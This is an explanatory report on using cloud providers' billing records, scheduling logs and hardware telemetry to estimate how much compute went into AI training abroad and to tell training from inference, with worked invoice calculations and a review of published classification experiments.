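# Cloud providers' billing and telemetry records as evidence of AI training abroad

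## What a training run leaves in a cloud provider's records

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A provider keeps the machines in its data centres, rents them out by the hour or the month, and bills each customer for measured use. The largest providers, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. They own and run data centres around the world. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that most estimates put about half of global data-centre capacity in the United States. Many AI developers rent from these companies because the machines that train a large model cost too much for most firms to buy and maintain.

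The same counts could help governments enforce rules that depend on how much computing goes into a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none of them has set up an independent technical means of checking them.

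Suppose a developer reports little training at home but has trained a large model abroad, in a data centre that a US or European cloud company operates. That company's head office probably knows a good deal about how much hardware the customer held, where, and for how long. It knows less about what the hardware was doing, and almost nothing about the model itself.

### Why a large run is hard to overlook

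Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which is a speed. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) use FLOP to measure the work a customer has done over a period and FLOP per second to measure the customer's capacity at a given moment. During training, a model works through a very large dataset and slightly adjusts its parameters, or internal numbers, at each step, which requires a great many multiplications and additions. According to Ansari, the totals for leading models have doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

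AI training runs on accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, calculated the hardware needed for a run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. To finish in 60 days, a developer would need at least 48,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, each achieving 40 per cent of its peak speed. Renting them at $5 per accelerator-hour would cost about $350 million. Faster chips reduce the number needed and prices have changed since 2023, but a run of this size still takes thousands of accelerators for weeks.

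The accelerators also have to be linked. In a common arrangement, each one processes its own share of the data, and then they all exchange parameter updates before continuing. Slow connections leave expensive chips idle, so developers want large clusters with very fast internal networks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) stated that large-scale training required chips in one physical place. That may be changing, and Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to any oversight based on compute. Heim and colleagues consider a run spread over several sites of the same provider relatively straightforward to detect, since the provider can see all of its sites and the customer's use of each. Runs spread over several providers are much harder to detect, because no single company holds the whole record.

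A run this large leaves traces before computation begins. When Heim and Egan wrote in 2023, accelerators were scarce, and a customer who wanted more than 512 of them usually had to negotiate with the provider. Providers often designed and built the cluster for that one customer, and contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars brought closer checks on the buyer. Heim and Egan concluded that providers "will likely notice" a run above the threshold. They inferred this from the circumstances of the time and did not test it. A provider could also notice a very large customer without knowing that the customer is training a model.

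### How a provider assigns, meters and monitors machines

The control plane is the software that assigns machines, manages accounts and meters use. A customer first opens an account, which at AWS requires a valid email address and form of payment, and then requests a type and number of machines. Scheduling software finds and allocates free servers, or nodes, each of which may contain several accelerators. The scheduling record is the software's log of which customer held which machines and when.

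On most rented machines, the provider runs a hypervisor, a layer of its own software between the hardware and the customer's programs. The hypervisor lets the provider divide one server among several users and keep them apart. However, Heim and Egan note that different customers do not normally share the same physical accelerator chip. This matters for evidence because, when a chip is not shared, each hour of its use belongs to a single account.

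Providers meter the allocation to produce a billing record, which links an account to a type of machine, a place, a period and a charge. According to Heim and colleagues, they charge for on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours, and for reserved machines in units from days to months. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes bill for it. They keep accelerator-hours for billing and can easily convert them to a total number of operations, as Egan and Heim (2023) observed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which proposed identity checks for large customers.

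Providers use a separate monitoring system to find failing machines. It tracks power draw, temperature and the state of the network. The accelerators also contain performance counters, small circuits that count events such as executed instructions. Engineers can read these counters with the chip maker's tools. Automatic measurements of this kind are called telemetry.

No major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use, so this section describes their records in general terms and cannot detail any one company's.

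### Five kinds of data

*Governing Through the Cloud* is still the fullest public account of what providers collect. Heim and colleagues sort the data into five categories and consider whether providers already collect each one and whether a customer could falsify it or get around it.

| Category | Examples | Already collected in 2024? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, customers can fake much of it |
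| Billing-related technical data | Hardware ordered, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster-level data | Power draw, network traffic between nodes | Yes, for maintenance | To a degree, by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node-level data | How busy the accelerators' cores and memory are | By some providers; the tools exist | To a degree, again probably at a cost in performance |
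| Code and data | Programs, training data, training settings | No | Unclear, since providers do not normally see it |

The billing row is the strongest because the provider's own system writes the entry, and the provider wants to be paid. A customer who needs 10,000 accelerators for two months cannot train on machines that the control plane never assigned. But the customer can hold them under a misleading name, so the billing row shares the first row's weakness, and a record may describe the machines accurately while misidentifying who was behind the account. A large contract reduces that risk because it brings people and lawyers into contact, but a genuine company can still front for another.

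Telemetry has a different weakness, in that its readings may be accurate but come from a job the customer has altered. Heim and colleagues expect that disguising a training run would waste computing, perhaps so much that it would not be worthwhile on a run costing tens of millions of dollars, but they did not measure this. Experiments are needed to show how well telemetry can distinguish training from other work.

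Cloud systems are designed to keep providers from seeing the last category of information. To learn which dataset a customer used or what kind of model came out, a provider would have to look at confidential code and data. AWS states that it prohibits its staff from remotely accessing customer data, with limited exceptions, and that it designs its systems to prevent such access. A possible workaround is confidential computing, in which protected hardware lets a customer prove a chosen fact about a job without revealing the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated these techniques for this purpose in commercial use.

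The fourth column concerns only customers. A provider can alter its own records, and the 2024 paper warns that providers and developers have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting when they are the same firm or have close financial ties.

The table above is based on the public privacy policies of six providers (AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda Labs) and on six interviews with commercial providers, large and small, held between October 2023 and February 2024. These sources are decent evidence that the data exist, but thin evidence of how many companies keep them, in what detail or for how long. The interviews supported the statement that providers "often" collect cluster- and node-level data to understand and optimise their customers' work, so some may not. An appendix to the paper says that "some" providers collect power and network readings,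 where the table says yes without qualification. The appendix also describes detailed counts of operations, the nearest thing to a direct measurement of compute, as an unusual degree of telemetry to keep on an individual customer.

Newer work has not really replaced this account. Ansari rates the use of providers' metadata and billing records "currently deployable" in 2026, but bases much of that judgement on the 2024 paper, so the two should not count as separate findings. Avellar and Grunewald, writing in September 2026, propose audits that would use allocation logs, billing or usage records, and, "where available", utilisation or power draw, which suggests that auditors still cannot count on finding telemetry. They class such audits as novel in export control, and their procedure also refers back to *Governing Through the Cloud*.

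### What can reach head office

Current contracts give firmer evidence on whether information about a run abroad may leave the country where the run took place. They distinguish between what customers put on the machines and what the provider learns from running them. Under AWS's customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, the customer chooses the region where its content will be stored. AWS promises not to access that content or move it elsewhere, except as needed to run the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order. But AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* exclude account and billing information, resource identifiers, tags and permissions from customer content, so the promise to keep content in its region does not cover them. Google Cloud made a similar distinction in a 2023 version of its privacy notice, where "Service Data" includes payments, configurations, usage and operational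 status.

Older AWS contracts were more explicit. An AWS customer agreement in a 2017 US securities filing allowed AWS to process "Service Attributes" (data about a customer's use of the service) for billing and administration, both in the region where the service was used and in AWS's US regions. The June 2020 text from AWS (2020) still had the clause. The clause shows that at least one hyperscaler expected to handle usage data from foreign sites in the United States, though not what data was sent there or in how much detail. Billing totals are the most likely to be sent. Second-by-second readings from individual chips are bulky and mostly useful locally, so a provider may well store them near the machines or keep them only briefly.

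The provider may sign the contract through a company in a third country, so the machines, the contract and the head office can fall under three different governments. At AWS, the contracting company generally depends on the customer's account country, not on where the machines are. Since June 2026, all customers in Mexico have contracted with a Mexican AWS company. A customer with a Brazilian billing address but no Brazilian tax number contracts with AWS's US company in Seattle.

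### Who runs the machines

So far the provider has run the site and dealt directly with the developer. Other arrangements are common, and they decide who holds the records:

- A provider-operated region is a group of data centres that the cloud company runs itself, with its own control plane, so that it holds the billing records, the scheduling records and whatever telemetry it collects.
- Bare-metal rental is the renting of whole machines on which the customer controls nearly all the software; the provider still controls the network and still bills for the time, but has difficulty collecting node-level data.
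- A reseller buys capacity from a provider and sells it on, so the provider's account may carry the reseller's name and not the developer's. (AWS's standard agreement forbids customers to resell.)
- A partner-operated region uses a hyperscaler's technology, but a separate local company runs it. In AWS's two mainland China regions, for example, customers contract with Beijing Sinnet Technology or Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology.
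- A self-operated facility is a data centre that the AI developer runs for itself; there is no outside provider, and any usage records are the developer's own.

Some of these can overlap, as when a developer rents bare-metal machines in a provider-operated region through a reseller. The provider's head office would then have a reliable count of accelerator-hours, and probably power and network readings, but little data from inside the machines. The account would be in the reseller's name.

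## What billing records contain and how they yield a compute estimate

The count of accelerator-hours comes from the provider's billing ledger. The major providers keep these ledgers private, but they document the cost data that customers can download to check their bills. The provider's billing system produces these files, so they are a reasonable guide to the minimum information the provider has.

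### What a usage line contains

AWS's downloadable billing record, the Cost and Usage Report, is a very large spreadsheet in which each line covers one kind of use by one account over one period. According to AWS's *Line item details*, a line gives the account number, the start and end times, the amount of use and a code for the type of use. For example, the code "USW2-BoxUsage:m2.2xlarge" stands for a high-memory machine in Oregon. Google Cloud's *Structure of Detailed data export* and Microsoft's *Understand cost details fields*, which covers Azure, list much the same information.

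| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Account that used the machine | Billing account and project | Billing account and subscription |
| Machine type | Part of the usage code | Machine specification | Product and meter names |
| Place | Region and zone | Country, region and zone | Region where the machine runs |
| Time step | Hour, day or month | Hour | Day |
| Quantity | Usage amount | Usage amount and unit | Units used that day |
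| Individual machine | ID, if the customer asks for it | Name and ID | ID |
| Reservation | Own columns and charge types | Name, and a label for unused capacity | ID, and a charge type for unused capacity |

A reservation is an advance commitment to a set amount of capacity, often at a lower price. Reservations matter here because large AI customers tend to use them.

None of these fields directly counts accelerators, so an auditor has to look up the machine type in the provider's catalogue, see how many accelerators it contains, and multiply. Google Cloud lists processor cores, memory and accelerators as separate products, so the auditor should add up only the accelerator lines to avoid counting the same machine several times.

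Hours of use are a much better guide to compute than dollars charged. AWS sets the hourly rate to zero on lines that a reservation covers, because the customer pays for the reservation on other lines. Azure lines can also show a nonzero quantity at zero cost when a contract includes some use at no extra charge. An auditor who searched only for large charges could miss thousands of machines in use.

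Anyone looking for training abroad also has to use the right location field, because Azure records two. The first is the region where the machine runs, and only this one reliably shows that a machine is in a foreign data centre. The second is the region of the meter, which is the price category Microsoft applies. If several regions share a meter, this field shows the meter's primary region. Records of purchases, as opposed to use, may have no location.

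A company can spread its machines over many AWS accounts and pay for them through one management account, so the auditor has to gather the member accounts before adding up their usage. Billing records can distinguish a reseller's customers from one another. Azure cost data for accounts under Microsoft's partner agreement include the reseller's name and the name of the end customer's account, and Google Cloud gives each of a reseller's customers a subaccount number. These fields help only if the reseller sets up a separate account for each customer and registers it honestly.

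### Time steps, corrections and retention

Hourly billing lines show when the number of machines rose and fell, and therefore how much computing speed the customer had at any time, though a two-month total doesn't require that much detail. Heim and colleagues want providers to work out the speed as well as the total, since a customer who divides a run among several providers may stay under a reporting threshold at each one. Azure's daily lines are slightly less clear about speed, because 24 machine-hours in a day could mean one machine running all day or 24 machines running for an hour. The machine IDs would show which.

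The figures also change after they first appear. AWS updates a report at least once a day, and the charges are estimates until it issues the invoice. At Google Cloud, usage that a service reports late can appear on the next month's invoice. Google Cloud corrects errors by adding new lines and leaving the original in place. If it charged $10 for usage on 1 January and the correct charge was $5, the customer later receives a line for minus $10 and another for $5, both dated 1 January. An auditor should therefore wait until the charges are final and sort the lines by date of usage rather than by invoice.

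How far back the data go depends on the tool. AWS (2023) offers 14 months of daily data by default in Cost Explorer, its tool for viewing costs, and up to 38 months of monthly data if the customer turns this on. Hourly data are available for only the past 14 days, according to AWS's *Configuring multi-year and granular data*. Microsoft lets Azure customers retrieve 13 months of data through its web portal and up to seven years through its programming interface.

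These limits apply to what a customer can retrieve, and the provider may well keep its own copy longer. AWS offers some evidence of this, since customers can ask its support team to fill in past data. In the AWS re:Post forum thread *extract billing report*, an AWS employee believed such requests could go back to 2015, even for customers who had never turned the reports on, but this is one employee's recollection and not a policy. The downloaded files sit in storage that the customer controls, so a customer who deletes them loses only its own copy.

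Much less is public about how a reading taken in, say, Singapore gets into the central billing system. The three providers give similar accounts of the first step, in which each cloud service measures its own use and reports it to the billing system at its own pace. Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data* gives this as one reason why cost data arrive at varying times. Google Cloud's details are usually available within a day. The central system's location and the amount of detail that crosses the border are harder to establish. Vantage's *What is AWS CostDataStorage?*, from a company that helps customers manage cloud costs, lists AWS's charge for storing detailed cost data in only two places, Northern Virginia and Ningxia in China. That would fit a single store in the United States for every AWS region outside China, but a price list is weak evidence of where data go. AWS's European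 Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for European customers, has its own billing console and may be another exception.

Heim and colleagues infer that every provider must have internal systems that record use accurately. The inference is persuasive for machine-hours, but outsiders cannot check it because providers have not published their metering procedures.

### From machine-hours to operations

The conversion takes one line of arithmetic:

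operations = accelerators × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines on the AI Act, as one of two ways for a developer to estimate training compute. The peak is the chip's highest theoretical speed, and utilisation is the average share of that speed the job achieves. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the cluster mixes types of chip, the developer uses an average peak, weighted by the number of each type.

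One of the Commission's examples estimates training compute from little more than a billing record would contain. A language model with one billion parameters took 370,000 hours on H100 accelerators, according to a document its developer published with it. The Commission assumed a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation, and arrived at about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The developer reported the hours in this case, but a cloud provider could also have supplied them.

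The Commission's other method estimates compute from the size of the model and its training data instead of from the hardware. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small pieces of text on which the model trained. A provider does not normally know either number, but where the developer has published both, anyone can use them to check the estimate from billing.

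Machine-hours and peak speed are fairly reliable inputs, but invoices do not show utilisation. Customers are still billed when accelerators sit idle waiting for data, other accelerators or repairs. Heim and colleagues therefore distinguish between theoretical and empirical compute budgets. Billing data are enough to calculate the theoretical budget, which is based on the machines' peak speed, how long the customer rented them, and an assumed utilisation. The empirical budget requires telemetry because it is based on measurements of what the hardware did, for instance by adding up how busy each accelerator's cores were.

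The theoretical budget limits the size of any single run, because one run can use at most everything the customer rented. Heim and Egan likewise write that chip-hours show the maximum compute available to a customer, which may have been split across several runs. But the limit is strict only if the calculation assumes 100 per cent utilisation. If an auditor assumes 40 per cent and the developer achieved 50, the real run could be a quarter larger than the supposed maximum. It is safer to calculate the ceiling at 100 per cent first and then estimate a likely range.

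The ceiling is most useful for ruling out a training run. A customer who held 1,000 H100s for 30 days could have performed at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations at the chip's 16-bit peak. That is about a quarter of the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the customer could not have trained a model that required that much compute on those machines alone in that period. A ceiling above the threshold shows only that such a run was possible.

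### A worked invoice

Suppose a European regulator obtains a June invoice for a customer in a region in Brazil. The invoice below is invented and combines features from several providers. Each machine contains eight H100s.

| Line | Dates of use | Machine-hours | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved machines, in use | 1–30 June | 1,440,000 | None; prepaid |
| Reserved machines, unused | 1–30 June | 144,000 | None; prepaid |
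| On-demand machines, reported late | 31 May | 48,000 | Hourly rate |
| Fee for a one-year reservation | – | 0 | Full price, paid in advance |

The first line records most of the computing, although almost all the money is on the last line, which records no use. June has 720 hours, so the first line's 1,440,000 machine-hours equal 2,000 machines running all month. The regulator leaves out the unused line, which covers another 200 machines that the customer paid for but did not start. The late line belongs to May, and the regulator sets it aside for now. It would add about 3 per cent to the total if the run began on 31 May.

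The first line then converts as follows:

- 1,440,000 machine-hours × 8 accelerators = 11,520,000 accelerator-hours
- 11,520,000 × 3,600 seconds = 4.15 × 10^10 accelerator-seconds
- 4.15 × 10^10 × 989 trillion operations per second = 4.1 × 10^25 operations

That is the ceiling for dense 16-bit arithmetic, in which the chip uses 16 binary digits for each number and does every multiplication without skipping zeros. The regulator then has to choose a utilisation. Published calculations have used 34 per cent (Heim and colleagues) and 40 per cent (Heim and Egan) for large runs, and 50 per cent (the Commission) for much smaller models. These are all assumptions, not measurements from a particular run. A range of 20 to 50 per cent covers them and allows for a badly tuned job.

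| Utilisation | Operations | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 8.2 × 10^24 | Below |
| 35 per cent | 1.4 × 10^25 | Above |
| 50 per cent | 2.1 × 10^25 | Twice as high |
| 100 per cent (ceiling) | 4.1 × 10^25 | Four times as high |

The estimate reaches the EU figure at about 24 per cent, which would be a poor result by the standard of those assumptions. If one model took up all the machines for the whole month, the customer therefore probably passed that figure. But the high estimate is two and a half times the low one. The Commission asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30 per cent, and an outsider with only this invoice could not promise that.

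A published model might narrow the estimate. If the customer later released a model with 200 billion parameters and reported training it on 12 trillion tokens, the Commission's second method would give 1.4 × 10^25 operations, in line with the middle row. This agreement would not prove that the model was trained on those machines. If the customer instead reported only 2 trillion tokens, much of the rented time would be unexplained.

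### Which peak figure to use

A well-known illustration in *Governing Through the Cloud* shows how easily these sums can go astray. Heim and colleagues state that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. With the dense 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the formula gives

60,000 × 989 trillion × 7,776,000 × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

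which is more than half as much again as the threshold. At that peak, about 38,000 accelerators would have been enough. To get 10^26 from the stated inputs, each chip would need a peak of only about 630 trillion operations per second. That is lower than the dense 16-bit peak of even the slower version of the H100, which comes on a plug-in card. The footnote with the 60,000 figure gives no peak speed, so the source of the difference is unclear.

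Heim and Egan's earlier figure for the same threshold, 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40 per cent utilisation, does fit a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, giving a total of 0.98 × 10^26. But the two illustrations, both from papers with Lennart Heim as a lead author, conflict whatever peak is assumed. The later one involves nearly twice as many chip-days (5.4 million against 2.9 million) at slightly lower utilisation, so it should yield about 1.6 times as many operations. The mistake, if it is one, does not affect the 2024 paper's argument, since a run of this size needs tens of thousands of accelerators either way. It would affect a rule that used 60,000 chips for 90 days as a stand-in for 10^26 operations, because customers could far exceed 10^26 operations without triggering the rule.

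An auditor can make a larger error than this by taking the wrong number from a specification sheet. Nvidia advertises some H100 speeds with "sparsity", a feature that skips zeros arranged in a certain pattern. The 16-bit peak with sparsity is about twice the dense one. Ordinary training does not use the feature, so the higher figure would double the estimate, to 3.1 × 10^26 in the 60,000-chip example.

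The number format is harder to settle, because the higher figure may be right. The H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, and developers can use 8-bit for part of a training run. Under the Commission's guidelines, every operation counts the same, whatever its precision. A customer who trained entirely in 8-bit format could have performed up to 8.2 × 10^25 operations on the machines in the Brazilian invoice, double the ceiling calculated above. At 20 per cent utilisation the total would be 1.6 × 10^25, so even the lowest estimate would exceed the EU figure. The invoice doesn't show which format the customer used, so an auditor who wants a true ceiling should use the fastest dense format the chip supports and give the 16-bit result next to it.

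### What an invoice leaves open

Billing data shows idle time only for reserved machines that the customer never started. Google Cloud labels this unused capacity, and Azure has a separate type of charge for it. Once a machine is running under the customer's account, it counts as used, even if its accelerators do nothing. If the 2,000 machines in Brazil stood ready for ten days in June while engineers fixed a problem with the training data, the invoice would be the same as if they had trained all month. A run that achieved 35 per cent for the remaining 20 days would average 23 per cent over the month and total 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU figure.

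The bill also would not show what work the machines did. Heim and colleagues give the example of a set of accelerators that could be used for one large training run, several small ones, or running a finished model for its users. At 35 per cent utilisation, a single model in the Brazilian case would have needed about 70 per cent of the month's machine time to reach 10^25 operations. If the customer spent a third of the month on small experiments and abandoned attempts, the largest model might have stayed below that figure. Heim and colleagues would use workload classification to divide the total among these uses, which requires evidence from outside the billing system.

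The Commission's rules also do not require developers to count everything that happens on a training cluster. Developers can leave out exploratory research that only taught their staff something, failed experiments in generating data, tests of the finished model, and recomputation, in which chips repeat some calculations to save memory. All of these use machine-hours, and recomputation would show up even in a perfect count of operations. A developer could therefore truthfully report much less compute than the provider's records suggest.

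In other cases the invoice understates the model's legal compute total. European Commission guidelines require developers to include the compute they used to generate private training data. If a model wrote 100 samples and the developer kept the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. When a developer builds on an existing model's parameters, the compute used to produce them also counts. Much of this work may have taken place in another country or on another company's machines. Billing records therefore give an upper limit on the compute the customer used on the rented accelerators, but the model's legal total can be higher.

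Long contracts cause a different problem, because a customer may pay for a year's capacity on one line. AWS puts upfront fees on separate lines and warns that certain subscription charges have a usage amount of zero. In Azure data, a purchase may lack the meter name and the location. For ordinary reservations, the use still appears on other lines. Azure gives the purchase and the later use the same order number, so an auditor can match them even after the customer has split or exchanged the reservation.

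It could be more serious for the customers of most interest here. The public documentation describes standard products, and a provider might bill a custom-built cluster as a fixed monthly sum, with no hourly lines. A common billing format from the FinOps Foundation, an industry group for managing cloud costs, now has separate fields for contracts, including the committed quantity, its unit, and the start and end dates. If the quantity is a number of accelerators of a known type, those fields are enough to calculate a ceiling. If it is a sum of money, the auditor needs the contract itself. Even then, the machines may have arrived months late or in batches, and the auditor would need the scheduling records to find out when the customer could start using them.

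## Scheduling logs and hardware telemetry: telling training from other work

Billing records do not show what kind of work a customer did, so an auditor has to infer it from scheduling logs and hardware telemetry. Researchers call this workload classification.

Scheduling records are less informative for a cloud provider than for, say, a university with its own cluster. The university's software starts every job, so its log has an entry for each one. But a cloud customer who rents a whole cluster can run its own job queue on it, and the provider's log may then show only a single allocation lasting for months. Copos and Peisert (2020) observed in *Catch Me If You Can* that even where job logs exist, they often give only the program's name, which may be as unhelpful as "a.out", a default name for compiled programs. The provider still has the list of machines, which it can compare with its own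 network map. Heim and colleagues suggest using the map to judge which machines could have worked on the same job, since machines sharing a job would need to communicate.

### What large-scale training looks like from outside

A training run repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. The accelerators run a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), then work backwards through it to calculate how each parameter should change (the backward pass). In synchronous training, which is typical of the largest models, they then exchange updates, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished.

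In 2024, Heim and colleagues listed the features they expected of very large training runs. The customer would use tens of thousands of accelerators and keep them about equally busy throughout. The machines would exchange data in regular patterns that depend on how the developer divided the work. Little data would pass between the cluster and the internet. A public inference service should look different, because requests and answers constantly cross the internet and demand changes over the day. These expectations are sensible, but the paper did not test them.

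Training activity is steady only on average. Within each second or so, power use rises while the accelerators calculate and falls while they exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use published measurements in which the calculating phase takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle and power then drops by about 30 per cent. Because all the accelerators pause together, the swings add up across the cluster, and data-centre and grid operators already treat them as an engineering problem. Inference has no shared rhythm because the servers continually add new requests to a batch and remove finished ones.

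Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, give another physical reason why training should stand out. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times as much energy as inference on it. This difference is of limited use to a provider, because the provider does not know how much text the customer processed, and inference on three times as much text would use about the same energy.

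### What a provider can measure on rented machines

The available signals depend partly on how the customer rents the machines. Virtual machines run on the provider's hypervisor, which bare-metal rentals normally lack. Confidential computing, which Nvidia's H100 supports, keeps the customer's code and data inside the processor, where the operator can't read them.

| Signal | Virtual machines | Bare-metal rental | Confidential computing |
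|---|---|---|---|
| Machines held, and when | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount and timing of network traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes, though not its contents |
| Power draw of a machine or rack | Yes, if metered | Yes, if metered | Yes, if metered |
| Activity counters inside the accelerator | Sometimes | Often only through the customer's software | Depends on the hardware and its settings |
| Code and data | Not normally | Not normally | No, by design |

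Heim and colleagues are the main source for what a provider can measure with and without access to the machine's software. The confidential-computing column is partly inferred from where the instruments are. A power meter on a rack or a counter in a network switch is outside the protected processor and should keep working. It is less certain that the provider can read the counters inside the chip, even on ordinary virtual machines. The provider may give the customer's virtual machine direct control of the whole accelerator, and the software that reads the counters could then be on the customer's side.

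Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a cloud tenant, who controls only the programs on a rented machine, and an operator, who controls all the software. A bare-metal customer falls in between. It does not own the building or the network, but it may control the software that reports the chip's activity, in which case it could falsify the reports.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes measuring how a chip responds, in timing and memory use, when neither the machine nor the chip can be trusted. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the most common AI accelerators. These measurements can indicate that an accelerator is doing real work, but showing that the work is training is harder.

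### Evidence that operators log these signals

The best public example of an operator's logs comes from a working research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) released the cluster's monitoring records in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*. The records cover each job's use of processors and accelerators, memory use, file-system activity and physical conditions. The collection now exceeds two terabytes.

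Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have also published records of this kind from their clusters, known as cluster traces. Heim and colleagues cite research published between 2019 and 2022 that used these traces as examples of companies analysing technical data for their own business purposes. They also cite Google and Alibaba to support their statement that some providers collect data from inside individual machines. The traces are good evidence that large companies can log jobs and machines on a large scale, and that at least these three have. They are much weaker evidence about a foreign customer's bare-metal cluster in another region, where the provider may have less access and different retention rules.

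According to Rahman and Tajdari, a 2023 Microsoft study measured the power that language models used across a fleet of Azure machines and found systematic differences between training and inference. So at least one hyperscaler has observed a signal in its own cloud that could help distinguish the two, although the study was about energy planning.

### Early experiments: recognising a known program

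Researchers have often cited the MIT data as evidence that classification works. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran 3,430 jobs on a cluster partition of 224 machines, each with two Nvidia V100 accelerators, and labelled each job with the model it was training. The jobs covered 26 variants of ten neural-network designs, and more than four-fifths of the jobs trained image models. The team recorded seven readings for each accelerator, including power, temperature and memory use, and tested whether a classifier could identify the variant from one minute of data.

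Tang and colleagues' most accurate classifier was right about 93 per cent of the time on a minute from the middle of the job, but only about 82 per cent on the first minute. They suspected that jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading data. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) achieved more than 95 per cent accuracy by summarising the whole recording instead of using one minute.

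That 95 per cent measures how well the classifier identified which neural network a job was training. Every labelled job was a training job, so the figure doesn't show how well a classifier can tell training from inference. It may also be somewhat high for the task it does measure. Many jobs used several accelerators and so produced several recordings, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have divided the 19,481 recordings at random without keeping each job together. Recordings from one job could therefore appear in both the classifier's training and test sets.

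Other early work used power alone. Copos and Peisert put one sensor on the supply to a 36-machine rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and ran 12 scientific benchmark programs 50 times each. For some programs, up to 97 per cent of the classifier's identifications were correct, and it found up to 95 per cent of the program's runs. Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads*, repeated the approach on a single IBM server. They scored 98 per cent on a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases when the benchmarks used one method of parallel programming, and 85 per cent when they used another. Neither experiment included AI or used accelerators. Together, they showed that a power meter can identify which of a few familiar programs is running, even when it covers a whole rack.

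### Separating training from inference on current hardware

By 2026 researchers were testing whether hardware telemetry could distinguish training from other work, which matters for a training threshold. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200, a recent data-centre accelerator. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Once a second they recorded nine readings the chips provide without slowing the job, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed.

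Their classifier classified 30-second periods of readings with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It identified 98.9 per cent of the training periods and mislabelled 3.06 per cent of the other periods as training. The paper presents this as a result for undisguised work, but the number of runs matches the whole collection, including 421 in which the researchers had disguised the training. The method also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When the researchers left each type of chip out of the examples in turn and tested the classifier on it, accuracy was above 99 per cent every time.

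In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing into one Nvidia H200 with a sensor clamped around its power cables. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognise when the parameters were updated at the end of a step, because memory speed limits this operation and the chip briefly draws less power. The experiment supports the physical explanation, but its sensor took ten million readings a second, which is more detail than an ordinary provider's archive would contain.

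A provider could also ask customers what they are running and check their answers, as Heim and colleagues proposed. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a version of this on one H200. The detector learned the chip's supply current only during declared inference and while idle, and raised an alarm when the current differed from both. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training. In 8.8 hours of declared work, it raised one false alarm.

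That approach depends on a complete set of reference recordings. When Kimpson removed the recordings of an idle chip from the set, the detector's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle. Cloud customers often change their models and software, so a provider would probably have to keep making new recordings to avoid similar mistakes.

The evidence for a whole facility comes from simulation. Kimpson and colleagues generated artificial power readings for a data centre and searched them for the rhythm of a training run, allowing the rhythm to drift as it does when a machine slows down or overheats. When the operator did not try to hide the run, their method found it in at least 96 per cent of five-minute periods, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but the inference part is the researchers' own model,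 which they have not checked against real readings.

### From eight accelerators to thousands

Heim and colleagues gave reasons in 2024 to doubt that the early results would hold in a commercial cloud. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers would use, and on only a few types and sizes of cluster. Rahman and Tajdari later addressed part of the hardware problem by covering nine chips. But they still chose and labelled the jobs themselves, and their largest job used eight accelerators in one machine, while a reportable run needs thousands.

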